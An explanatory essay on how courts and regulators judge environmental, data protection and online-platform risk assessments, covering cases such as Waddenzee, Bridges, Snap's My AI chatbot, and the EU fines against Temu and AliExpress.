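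Challengers have had less success when an authority includes an effect but gives it little weight. In 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld permission for a gas-fired power station with carbon capture on Teesside. The minister had accepted an estimate of about 20 million tonnes of greenhouse gases and called the effect significant and adverse, but approved the station because national policy treated such plants as necessary. A campaigner, Dr Boswell, argued that the minister should have measured the emissions against a benchmark such as a national carbon budget. The court held that whether to use a benchmark, and which one, was for the minister to judge. *Finch* concerned what an assessment must cover and did not control how much weight the decision maker gave to each effect.

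The Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 allows ministers to replace the present system with Environmental Outcomes Reports, in which developers would show how a project contributes to outcomes that ministers choose. These reports were still a proposal in April 2026, according to *We're Going on a Bear Hunt* (Nestor, 2026). Nestor fears that ministers could use the new system to leave out inconvenient effects. The risk is real because the majority in *Finch* was interpreting the words "direct and indirect effects", which a new law could change.

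### No reasonable scientific doubt

The EU's Habitats Directive protects particular sites by limiting what authorities may approve there. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), known as *Waddenzee*, Dutch for the Wadden Sea. The Dutch government had licensed fishers to collect cockles by machine in a protected part of that sea. Two conservation groups argued that the machines permanently damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks.

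Most of the available studies did not clearly show significant harm. The government had also closed some areas to cockle fishing and, in years when food was scarce, reserved enough cockles and mussels to meet 60% of the birds' average food needs. Its policy was to err on the side of protecting nature only when there was "obvious doubt" that the fishing was safe. A Dutch court asked whether the directive allowed this.

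The European Court of Justice set a much stricter, two-step test. First, the authority must require an assessment unless objective information rules out a significant effect on the site. Second, the assessment must use the best scientific knowledge to identify every aspect of the project that could undermine the site's conservation objectives, alone or in combination with other projects. The authority may then approve the project only if it is certain that the project will not harm the site's integrity, which means "no reasonable scientific doubt remains".

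The court's test put the burden of uncertainty on the fishers, who needed evidence that their work was safe. Under the Dutch policy, studies that did not clearly show harm had supported the licences. The court's test required more, because a study can miss harm if it is too small or too short. The court left the Dutch judges to apply the test to the licences, but made clear that the authorities could not approve the fishing while its safety was uncertain.

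The court later held in *Sweetman v An Bord Pleanála* (2013), a case about a bypass around Galway in Ireland, that an assessment cannot have gaps and must contain "complete, precise and definitive findings" that remove all reasonable scientific doubt. An authority therefore cannot rely on its own confidence that a project is safe when a study is missing. *The Use of Scientific Evidence in Precautionary Decision-Making in EU Environmental Law* (Jennings, 2022) describes the court as having read such evidence requirements into nature conservation law.

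### The Derbyshire landfill under both tests

Suppose the Derbyshire landfill had been next to a protected wetland fed by the same groundwater. The company recognised in its environmental statement that rainwater passing through the waste could carry pollution into nearby water. It planned to line the pit with at least a metre of clay or an equivalent material, and to collect and remove the polluted liquid. It would finish the design after a detailed risk assessment, which it had not yet done. It predicted that the remaining effect would be low.

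In an ordinary assessment, the council could reasonably accept this because the statement identified the danger and described the protection. The Environment Agency also had no objection in principle and would examine the details before the site could operate. Under *Waddenzee*, the council would have had to refuse permission at that stage, even if the lining would have worked perfectly, because the study that might have removed the doubt did not yet exist.

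The health evidence shows the same contrast, although the *Waddenzee* test protects habitats, not people. The health authority called a recent study of people living near landfills inconclusive and said it did not have enough evidence to object. The council's director conceded that a risk to health "cannot entirely be dismissed", but Sullivan thought the council had responded reasonably. If the council had needed to rule out reasonable scientific doubt, four years of data on birth defects from a few local areas would probably not have been enough.

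The law requires stronger evidence to protect ducks than to protect the residents of a mining village, partly because the landfill also needed a pollution permit, which gave the residents further protection.

### Is the stricter test too strict?

The European Court of Justice defended its test by arguing that a less stringent one would not prevent harm to protected sites as effectively. Another argument for the test is that a damaged habitat may never recover, while a developer who is refused permission can often return with better evidence. The test also gives developers a reason to pay for research. Under a lenient test, a developer may be better off not looking for harm, because a lack of evidence counts in its favour.

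The main complaint about the test is that authorities must refuse a safe project if nobody can show that it is safe. English housebuilders have made a similar complaint about homes near polluted rivers, where each new house adds only a little nitrogen or phosphorus to the water.

The test has limits that partly answer this complaint. The doubt must be reasonable and scientific, so an objector cannot defeat a project with speculation. An effect counts as significant only if it threatens the site's conservation objectives. An authority can even approve a harmful project if there is no alternative, the project serves an overriding public interest, and the state compensates for the damage to the wider network of protected sites.

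That last exception helps a major road or port more than a cockle fishery. A small business can rarely show an overriding public interest, even if its work is probably harmless, and the research it needs may cost more than the work would earn. The complaint is therefore strongest for small projects, although many small projects can together seriously damage a site.

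## How do courts and regulators judge a data protection impact assessment?

Under the GDPR, an organisation may accept some risk to the people whose data it uses, but it must examine that risk in a DPIA before it starts. The DPIA does not have to rule out harm, unlike the assessment of a cockle fishery in a protected sea, which must. British courts and regulators check that the organisation covered the required subjects and understood the law, and they mostly defer to its conclusions. Spain's regulator has examined more closely whether the organisation needed the data at all.

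### What a DPIA must contain

Article 35 of the GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment when it plans to use personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms", particularly with new technology. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data and why, assess whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out how it will address them.

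The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains these requirements in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), a ruling on a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. The description should cover how the organisation collects, shares and keeps the data, how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns and what they would expect. To assess necessity, the organisation asks whether its plan will work and whether other reasonable means would achieve the same result. It then rates how likely and severe each harm is, and records how far each safeguard would reduce the risk. The harms include more than lost privacy because the ICO reads "rights and freedoms" to include the other rights in the European Convention on Human Rights.

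Article 36 requires an organisation to consult the regulator before processing begins if the DPIA shows that the processing would create a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Read literally, this could cover any project that would be high-risk without safeguards. In the Snapchat case, the ICO instead asked whether a high risk remained once the safeguards were in place. Under that approach, an organisation that rates the remaining risk as "medium" can start without consulting the regulator, which gives it an incentive to choose that rating.

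Most organisations use their own forms for these assessments. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, proposed a common one (*Enhancing compliance and consistency*, 2026). The consultation ran until 9 June. The law firm A&O Shearman expects all the EU's regulators to accept the form readily (*EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*). A common form makes empty sections easier to spot, but an organisation can fill in every section and still reason badly.

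### Facial recognition in Cardiff

The leading British case on a DPIA concerns a police trial of live facial recognition. Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used the technology at about 50 public events. Cameras on police vehicles and poles filmed people passing by, and software measured their faces and compared them with a watchlist of several hundred people. The police may have scanned around 500,000 faces. If a face matched nobody on the watchlist, the system deleted the face's measurements immediately.

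Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice, once in a shopping street and once at a protest outside a defence exhibition. He argued that the police had breached his right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention, and that their DPIA was defective. The police had written it under section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which places a duty on law enforcement similar to the one in Article 35 of the GDPR.

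Two High Court judges rejected Bridges's claim in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019). They held that a court must decide for itself whether an organisation has met its duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), so a reasonable attempt is not enough. But because any assessment involves judgment, a court should not second-guess one made conscientiously. A DPIA fails if it rests on a "demonstrably false" basis or if the work behind it is "clearly lacking".

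The judges thought the police's DPIA was adequate. In it, the police explained how the system worked, discussed intrusions into privacy and set out how long they would keep each kind of data. They concentrated on people on the watchlists, but also recognised that the system would process the faces of everyone else.

Bridges appealed and won. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), three Court of Appeal judges agreed that some criticisms of the DPIA were unfair. The police had openly written that they intended to process as many people as possible, and had explained why they believed the system would comply with Article 8.

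That belief was wrong, because the police's rules left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category covered people about whom the police wanted intelligence, with no clear limit on who they were. The rules also didn't require officers to have grounds for thinking that anyone on the list would be at the chosen place. The interference with private life was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires.

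The DPIA therefore failed. The police had assumed that their rules satisfied Article 8, so they had not assessed the risk that officers would use this freedom arbitrarily, and had proposed nothing to limit it. The Court of Appeal held that they had neither properly assessed the risks to people's rights nor addressed the measures needed to reduce those risks.

The ruling held the police to a demanding standard. Two High Court judges had read Article 8 as the police did, so a careful author could have made the same mistake. The appeal judges also rejected the argument that the two deployments were disproportionate, because they considered the effect on Bridges negligible. In practice, a court may defer to an organisation's judgment about how serious a risk is, but it will not defer to the organisation's view of the law.

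In the appeal, the Information Commissioner, who had joined the case to help the court, complained that the police's DPIA did not address possible racial and gender bias or what would happen to people whom the software wrongly matched. The judges did not rule on these complaints because they fell outside the grounds of appeal, so the court did not decide how thoroughly the police had to analyse those risks.

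### What the police had not found out about the software

Bias did matter to the part of the case about section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. This public sector equality duty is separate from the duty to write a DPIA, but the High Court had based its test for DPIAs partly on equality cases because both duties require an organisation to think about possible harm before it acts.

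The Court of Appeal restated the main principles. A public body must consider equality before and while it makes a policy, and continue to do so afterwards. It must do this "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind", and cannot hand the duty to someone else. It must get any relevant information it lacks, which often means consulting the people affected. Once it has done this, it can decide for itself how much weight to give each consideration.

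South Wales Police wrote only one equality assessment, in April 2017. The High Court saw "an air of unreality" in Bridges' complaint because nobody had shown that this particular software was biased. The Court of Appeal thought this reasoning "put the cart before the horse". Bridges did not have to prove bias, because the purpose of the equality duty was to make the police check for it.

The police offered statistics that an officer, Dominic Edgell, had collected from deployments up to June 2018. The software had produced 290 alerts, and most were wrong.

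| People who triggered an alert | Alerts | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 (34%) | 124 (66%) |
| Women | 102 | 18 (18%) | 84 (82%) |
| All | 290 | 82 (28%) | 208 (72%) |

Alerts about women were more likely to be false, although men accounted for about 60% of the false alerts. Edgell attributed many of the false alerts about women to two women on the watchlists whose faces had unusually generic features. He also found that 98% of the people correctly matched and 98.5% of those wrongly matched were "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias.

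The figures could not support that conclusion because Edgell did not know who had walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. If 1.5% of the crowd were not white north Europeans, that group would have received its proportionate share of the false alerts. If the group made up only 0.5% of the crowd, the software would have been about three times as likely to misidentify its members as everyone else.

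The police could not recover the missing numbers because the system deleted unmatched faces to protect people's privacy. The Court of Appeal accepted this but said the software might still have a built-in bias that needed testing. A test on photographs of people whose sex and ethnicity were already known would not have needed the deleted data.

A manager at the software's supplier said that the company had trained the system on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnic groups. But the company would not release the details, which it considered commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could determine whether the software was biased without thoroughly evaluating the training data.

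The judges did not decide which expert was right. They said the company's secrecy might be understandable, but the police still had to meet their own duty. The police had never checked the software for unacceptable bias, either directly or through an independent tester, and had obtained the manager's statement only to answer the lawsuit.

The police also relied on having an officer check every match before anyone approached the person. The Court of Appeal held that this was not enough. The duty concerned how the police made their decision, so a safeguard at the end could not replace an earlier inquiry. People make mistakes when they identify faces, particularly those of strangers, and the police could not learn from the officer's check whether the software itself was biased. The court also refused to relax the duty for what was only a trial, since a trial is a good time to gather such information.

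The court declared that the police had breached Article 8, the DPIA requirement and the equality duty, and both sides agreed that Bridges needed no further remedy. The equality ruling is more useful than the DPIA ruling for assessing a complex product, because in it the judges explained what an organisation must do when it does not know how its technology behaves. But private companies do not generally owe the equality duty, and the judges did not say that the same principles applied to DPIAs.

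In a second challenge to police facial recognition, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court did not decide whether any DPIA was adequate. It upheld the London police's policy because the policy set clear limits on whom officers could look for and where. The claimants did not rely on the equality duty. The academic William Page, writing for Inforrm, a media law blog, called the neglect of that duty a missed opportunity.

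One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, had reason to doubt the value of human checks, because officers had stopped him after the software matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. They questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He has said he intends to appeal.

### Snapchat's chatbot

The ICO considered a DPIA for generative AI in its dispute with Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Snap's chatbot, My AI, ran on a language model from OpenAI. Snap began considering the idea in January 2023, dated its first DPIA 24 February, and released the chatbot to paying subscribers three days later. More than a third of its daily British users in the following weeks were aged 13 to 17. On 19 April, Snap opened My AI to all Snapchat users in Britain.

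When the ICO asked to see the DPIA, Snap called it a "live document" and declined to share it at that point. The ICO then used its legal powers to demand every version, and Snap provided four.

In October 2023 the UK Information Commissioner's Office announced a provisional finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of its chatbot before launch, particularly the risks to children (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, spoke of a "worrying failure" (City AM, *Worrying failure*). He proposed to make Snap stop using British users' data for the chatbot until it had a compliant data protection impact assessment.

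According to the later ICO decision, Edwards had provisionally found faults under all four of Article 35's headings:

- **Description:** Snap had not clearly explained how it used conversations for advertising or how long it kept different kinds of data.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** It had not considered whether people would tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box.
- **Risks:** It had not assessed the risks of aiming advertisements at teenagers, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, or of users, particularly teenagers, failing to understand how such a new technology used their data.
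- **Safeguards:** It had written that the risks would be worse for teenagers, but the first two versions contained no extra protection for them. It also relied on company policies to prevent anyone from tracking conversations, without saying what the policies were.

Snap sent a fifth version in November 2023. It traced the data step by step from the user to OpenAI and, for some queries, to Microsoft, which supplied advertisements. It identified seven general risks, such as harmful answers and teenagers relying on the chatbot for emotional support, and gave reasons for each rating. The earlier versions had given only single words such as "probable" and "significant". It then listed the safeguards, the remaining risk, and the other measures Snap had considered and rejected. A separate section examined the risks to teenagers under each of the 15 principles in the ICO's code on children's services.

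The ICO decided in May 2024 that this version complied, so it had no grounds to order Snap to stop. The differences from the earlier versions show that the ICO mainly wanted an explanation for each rating and a link between each risk and a safeguard.

All four early versions of Snap's assessment also rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it as "accepted". With that rating, Article 36 required Snap to consult the ICO before launch, but it had not. Snap said the rating was a mistake. An executive testified that staff had agreed on "medium" at meetings just before the launch, but that someone had recorded the result wrongly and nobody had noticed when the company updated the document.

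The ICO remarked that Snap had repeated such an important error four times despite describing its process as rigorous. It still accepted Snap's explanation and found no breach of Article 36. If the explanation was true, Snap's staff had updated the DPIA three times without properly reading its most serious conclusion, which is a reason to doubt that the document guided their decisions.

The trade publication Decision Marketing called the outcome a "let off" in *ICO steps up GenAI warning despite Snapchat let off*. The criticism is partly fair, because Article 35 requires an assessment before processing begins and Snap produced a compliant one almost nine months after launch. The ICO based its decision on the position in November 2023 and did not finalise its provisional finding about the launch. A company could conclude that it can release a product with a thin DPIA and improve it if the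 regulator complains.

The ICO could answer that it had proposed ordering Snap to correct its DPIA, and that Snap had corrected it. The investigation may also have affected the product, since Snap later told the ICO that it had changed its privacy policy, the notice shown to new chatbot users, and its Family Centre. But correcting the DPIA did not protect the teenagers who used the chatbot before the correction.

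The decision also did not establish that Snap's analysis was right. Snap had concluded that users would probably be "more tentative" with a chatbot than with older services. The ICO was satisfied that Snap had considered the question and did not decide whether this conclusion was correct, although it had earlier pointed to evidence that people were sharing sensitive information with My AI. It also did not examine whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data. *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, by the data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman, treats the ruling mainly as guidance on how to write a DPIA.

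### Spanish fines for deficient assessments

Spain's data protection authority has been more willing to punish an organisation for a poor DPIA. Its largest recent case concerned Aena, which runs the country's airports. Aena had tested facial recognition to let passengers check in luggage, pass security and board without showing documents. The trials began in 2019 and registered more than 62,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined 11M over biometric boarding program*.

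The authority found that Aena had not assessed whether using biometric data was proportionate. Aena had also failed to show that it needed facial data when less intrusive methods, such as QR codes, digital boarding passes and document scans, were available. Aena's choice of system made this more serious, because it stored the facial data centrally and searched it to identify each passenger.

Aena had consulted the authority twice but had not corrected the shortcomings, The Spanish Eye reported in *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025). The consultations therefore did not protect the company, and in November 2025 the authority fined it and ordered it to suspend biometric processing until it had a compliant DPIA. The fine was €10,043,002, according to Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2026). The law allows fines above €10 million for companies with a large enough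 turnover.

The same authority fined Fútbol Club Barcelona €500,000 for not carrying out an adequate DPIA before it used face and voice recognition in 2023 to update the records of its roughly 143,000 members. The authority dropped a separate charge about the use of sensitive data, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*, so the fine was for the inadequate assessment alone.

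An assessment can also fail by leaving people out. In an earlier case, the supermarket chain Mercadona installed facial recognition in its shops, but its DPIA did not account for the risks to its own employees, whose data the system also processed. The Spanish data protection authority called the DPIA insufficient and incomplete. Hunton's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR* explains that the authority also found the whole system unlawful. The €2,520,000 fine therefore cannot be attributed to the DPIA alone.

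These decisions come from one country and all concern biometric data, which the GDPR protects especially strictly, so other European regulators might not be as severe about an ordinary customer database or even a chatbot.

Aena said it would appeal. It called the penalty disproportionate and described the offence as a supposed breach of a "formal obligation" (Aena, 2025). Aena is right that the fine was for a deficient assessment, and it had already suspended the programme in June 2024. But the missing comparison mattered because, if a boarding pass would have worked nearly as well, Aena had little reason to collect its passengers' facial data. An honest comparison might have led it to abandon the scheme before it began.

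## How are the risk assessments of large online platforms judged?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks whether a platform has assessed its risks "diligently". In 2026 it fined two online marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, for failing to do so. The Commission compared the marketplaces' answers with evidence it had gathered itself. This went further than the Snapchat case, in which the British data protection regulator mainly checked whether the company had considered each question and explained its answer.

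### What the Digital Services Act requires

The duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 of the DSA requires them to assess their systemic risks every year, and also before they introduce any feature that is "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The assessment must be specific to the service and weigh how severe and how probable each risk is. It must cover:

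- the spread of illegal content;
- effects on fundamental rights;
- effects on elections, public debate and public security;
- effects on minors, public health, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must consider how the design of its platform affects these risks, including its advertising, moderation and recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees). It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request.

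Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have found. This duty is separate from the duty to assess risks, but a company that underestimates a risk will probably also do too little about it.

Under Article 37, the company pays an independent auditor to check each year whether it has met these and other duties. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. Article 42 requires the company to send the assessment and the audit report to the regulators, and to publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. It can remove confidential information from the public version. The public may therefore wait a long time to read an assessment. Most people could not read the first ones under the DSA, made in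 August 2023, until November 2024.

### Temu's chargers and baby toys

Temu is a Chinese-owned marketplace that sells cheap goods to European shoppers. The European Commission fined it €200 million on 28 May 2026 for an inadequate 2024 risk assessment, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce, when it should have used evidence about its own service, such as public reports and product tests. It had seriously underestimated how often European shoppers were likely to come across illegal products. It had also failed to properly assess how its design could spread those products, particularly through its recommender system and a scheme that pays influencers to promote goods. Catalina Goanta, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, said the Commission had never before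 recognised influencer marketing as a risk factor under Article 34 (quoted in Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

To prove the second fault, the Commission paid an independent testing organisation to buy products from Temu as an ordinary customer would. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed that products in these categories often broke the rules.

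The Commission also used Temu's 2024 and interim 2025 reports, its replies to two formal requests for information, and evidence from third parties. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, had complained about Temu in May 2024. Its own tests, published in February 2025, found toys with up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm.

The tests show that dangerous products were easy to find on Temu, but not what share of all its products was illegal. The testers chose which products to buy, and customs officers may be more likely to inspect parcels that look suspicious. The Commission's announcement gives neither the failure rates nor Temu's own estimate, so outsiders can't tell how much they differed. The finding about generic data is easier to defend, because an industry-wide estimate would have been a poor basis for judging Temu's risks even if it had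 turned out to be right.

American courts reviewing an environmental impact statement rarely ask whether its forecasts were correct. The European Commission came closer to asking that question when it judged Temu's risk assessment, but it did not punish Temu for failing to predict the future, because in 2024 Temu could have bought and tested chargers sold on its own platform.

Temu called the fine disproportionate. It said the decision concerned its first DSA assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems. It also said it had "engaged constructively" with the Commission and had since taken further steps to strengthen its risk assessment.

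The later improvements do not invalidate the finding, because the DSA already required an adequate assessment in 2024. The Commission was stricter here than the ICO, which judged Snap's corrected DPIA and took no action over the earlier versions.

After such a finding, the company must submit an action plan. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, gives an opinion on the plan, and the Commission then decides whether to accept it. On 26 October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu promised a risk analysis specific to its own platform and "reliable metrics" to show whether its safeguards work. It will also examine the limits of its moderation, the effects of its recommender system, and how sellers use its features to promote illegal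 goods. It has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November.

The May decision dealt only with the assessment. In November the Commission reached the preliminary view that Temu's safeguards were also too weak, citing ineffective product checks, poor moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Because assessing risks is a separate duty, the Commission could fine Temu before deciding whether its safeguards were adequate, though a better assessment would not by itself remove dangerous products from sale.

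### AliExpress and its moderators

On 20 July 2026 the European Commission fined AliExpress, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, €550 million. The decision covered both AliExpress's risk assessment and its safeguards, according to the Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

AliExpress had overestimated how well it detected and removed illegal products. CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, a Spanish account of the decision, explains that the company had also not realistically considered how few moderators it had to review them. An assessment can truthfully list human review as a safeguard, but that review may achieve little if each reviewer has too many products to check.

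The company had also measured its moderation with a single indicator, which did not show how well it stopped illegal products from appearing or reappearing in a similar form. The Commission's announcement did not name the indicator. A count of removed listings, for example, would have this weakness, since it could rise just because sellers were posting more illegal goods.

AliExpress had not adequately assessed the effects of its recommendations and advertising either. In its own tests, the Commission found that the platform had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. It also relied on the company's 2023 and 2024 assessments, the company's answers to formal requests, and information from third parties.

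The findings about safeguards showed some of the same problems. Illegal products stayed online for weeks after AliExpress detected them, and shops remained open after the company penalised them. Sellers could avoid stricter checks by putting a product in the wrong category, and PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) notes that AliExpress assigned too few staff to catch them. An honest study of staffing might have revealed this weakness before sellers exploited it.

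AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it ignored the company's "sound risk management framework" and recent improvements. It also said it had worked to meet the Commission's "evolving expectations", DW reported. That objection has some force, because the DSA does not say how many moderators a platform needs or which metrics it should use, and the Commission itself reduced the fine partly because the law was new. The fine was less than 1% of Alibaba's €120 billion turnover, according to Eunews (2026). The maximum is 6%, which would be about €7.2 billion.

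The law firm Lewis Silkin says AliExpress will reportedly appeal, but in the statement quoted by Corder (2026), in *‘It is a failure by AliExpress’*, the company said only that it was "considering all available options". Temu also said it was considering its options. An appeal would go to the EU's General Court, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Until the EU's courts rule on such a case, the Commission largely decides what a "diligent" assessment is.

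AliExpress had until 20 October to submit its action plan. If it used all of that time, the Commission's decision is due around 20 December. The Board's opinion does not bind the Commission. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board thought some of X's proposals were insufficient after an earlier fine over advertising transparency and data access. The Commission still accepted X's plan once X had clarified it.

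### Preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok

The Commission has made similar accusations against social media companies, although these are only preliminary findings, which the companies can contest before it decides.

In April 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta's assessment of the risk that children under 13 would use Instagram and Facebook was "incomplete and arbitrary". Meta's terms set a minimum age of 13, but a child could enter a false date of birth and nothing effective would stop them. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the assessment contradicted extensive evidence that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 used one or both services. Meta also seemed to have disregarded research showing that younger children are more vulnerable to harm.

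The Commission accuses Meta of disregarding evidence that others had gathered, whereas Temu had not gathered enough evidence about its own service. An American court might also object to disregarding evidence, as one did when the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management ignored the report about Rice's whale. The Commission has also told Meta to change its method, so a new estimate of the number of children would probably not be enough.

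On 3 December the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta had not sufficiently assessed recurring tactics in scam advertisements, such as AI-generated videos or images of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly reports. Yearly reports can become evidence against a company because they show how long it has known about a problem.

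The case against TikTok concerns the design of its feed, which may show a user one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image because the user watched similar videos before. In November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommender system creates or worsens this risk (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Temu and AliExpress had made a similar omission with illegal products. A risk assessment that covers only what users post, and not the platform's design, will probably be found inadequate.

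### Did X have to assess Grok before launch?

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in this way.

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform. The investigation also covers whether X should have written a separate assessment and sent it to the Commission before introducing those features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

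The answer to the second question depends on whether the features were likely to have a "critical impact" on X's risks. The case for an early assessment is strong because a tool that lets anyone make sexual images of real people and post them on the same network directly affects several of the risks listed in Article 34. X might reply that it could not have foreseen how people would use a general chatbot, but that argument would be weaker for a feature that edits photographs of people, because people had already misused other image tools to make sexual images of real people.

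Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk assessment reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. Article 34 covers a service and its "related systems". After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, she concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have included it.

She also found that X had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", even though it recognised that offenders try to evade its controls. X had concentrated on checking users' ages and on children's access to the platform, which would do little to protect a child whose photograph an adult had uploaded.

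If Vergnolle is right, X's omission is harder to detect than a poor estimate, because a regulator can test a written forecast but may not notice a missing subject until someone is harmed. Under the DSA, the company first decides which systems are related and which features are critical, and the Commission may disagree only later.

In its 2026 report, X acknowledges that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But it treats this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, the week a separate ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect under the EU AI Act.

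### ChatGPT's first assessment

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, so its first risk assessment is due by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million users in the EU, but many people use the chatbot without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a "related system". The phrase also matters in the Grok case, so a decision against X could widen what OpenAI has to assess.

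Even if the chat function falls outside the duty, Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI must examine how the design of its model affects the search answers, including the training data and how the model selects and ranks sources. They also expect the assessment to cover advertising in ChatGPT and the effect on news publishers, whose visibility depends on which sources the chatbot cites.

After the Temu case, OpenAI would be unwise to rely on general research about chatbots when it has evidence about its own users. The Commission receives the assessment first, and the public might not see it until 2028 if the audit and publication follow the same timetable as for the first platforms.

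### What the outside audits have and have not caught

At least one auditor has rejected a company's reasoning. The pornography site Pornhub refused to check the age of all its users, arguing that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, did not accept this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

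The Commission reached a similar preliminary view in 2026. It criticised the risk assessments of Pornhub and three other pornography sites, and their practice of only asking visitors to declare their age, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026). The auditor's first negative rating did not persuade Pornhub to change its position, and an auditor cannot fine a company or order it to do anything.

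Audits seem to have played a smaller part in the marketplace cases. When the Commission announced its decisions on Temu and AliExpress, it listed evidence that included tests, company documents and information from third parties, but it did not mention an audit report. The lists were incomplete, so auditors may have helped without the Commission mentioning it. The public evidence that the products were dangerous came from the Commission's testers and a consumer group.

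In its second annual report on systemic risks, published in July 2026, the Board found that outsiders had consistently identified risks that the platforms' own assessments missed, according to Jahangir. An auditor who starts from the company's list of risks may check the work on those risks carefully and still not notice what the company left out. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. To protect the auditor's independence, the DSA restricts other work for the same company and bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want to keep the client.

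Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports and audits do not establish whether a company is keeping its users safe, even when the audit result is good.

### Britain's "suitable and sufficient" test

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content, the same standard that employers' assessments of workplace risks must meet. Services that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

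Under Ofcom's guidance, a service should assess each kind of illegal content separately, consult Ofcom's profiles of what makes services risky, and use evidence such as complaints and past incidents. Larger or riskier services may also need product tests or independent experts. An assessment based on the industry as a whole, like Temu's, would probably fall short of this guidance too.

The British duties apply to small forums as well as the largest platforms, and their rule on new features is also broader than the DSA's. A service must carry out a further assessment before it makes any "significant change" to its design or operation, while the DSA requires an early assessment only for features likely to have a "critical impact". When Ofcom opened its own investigation into X over Grok in January 2026, it asked whether X had updated its assessment before making such a change. X would find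 it harder to deny that adding an image editor was a significant change than to deny that it was likely to have a critical impact.

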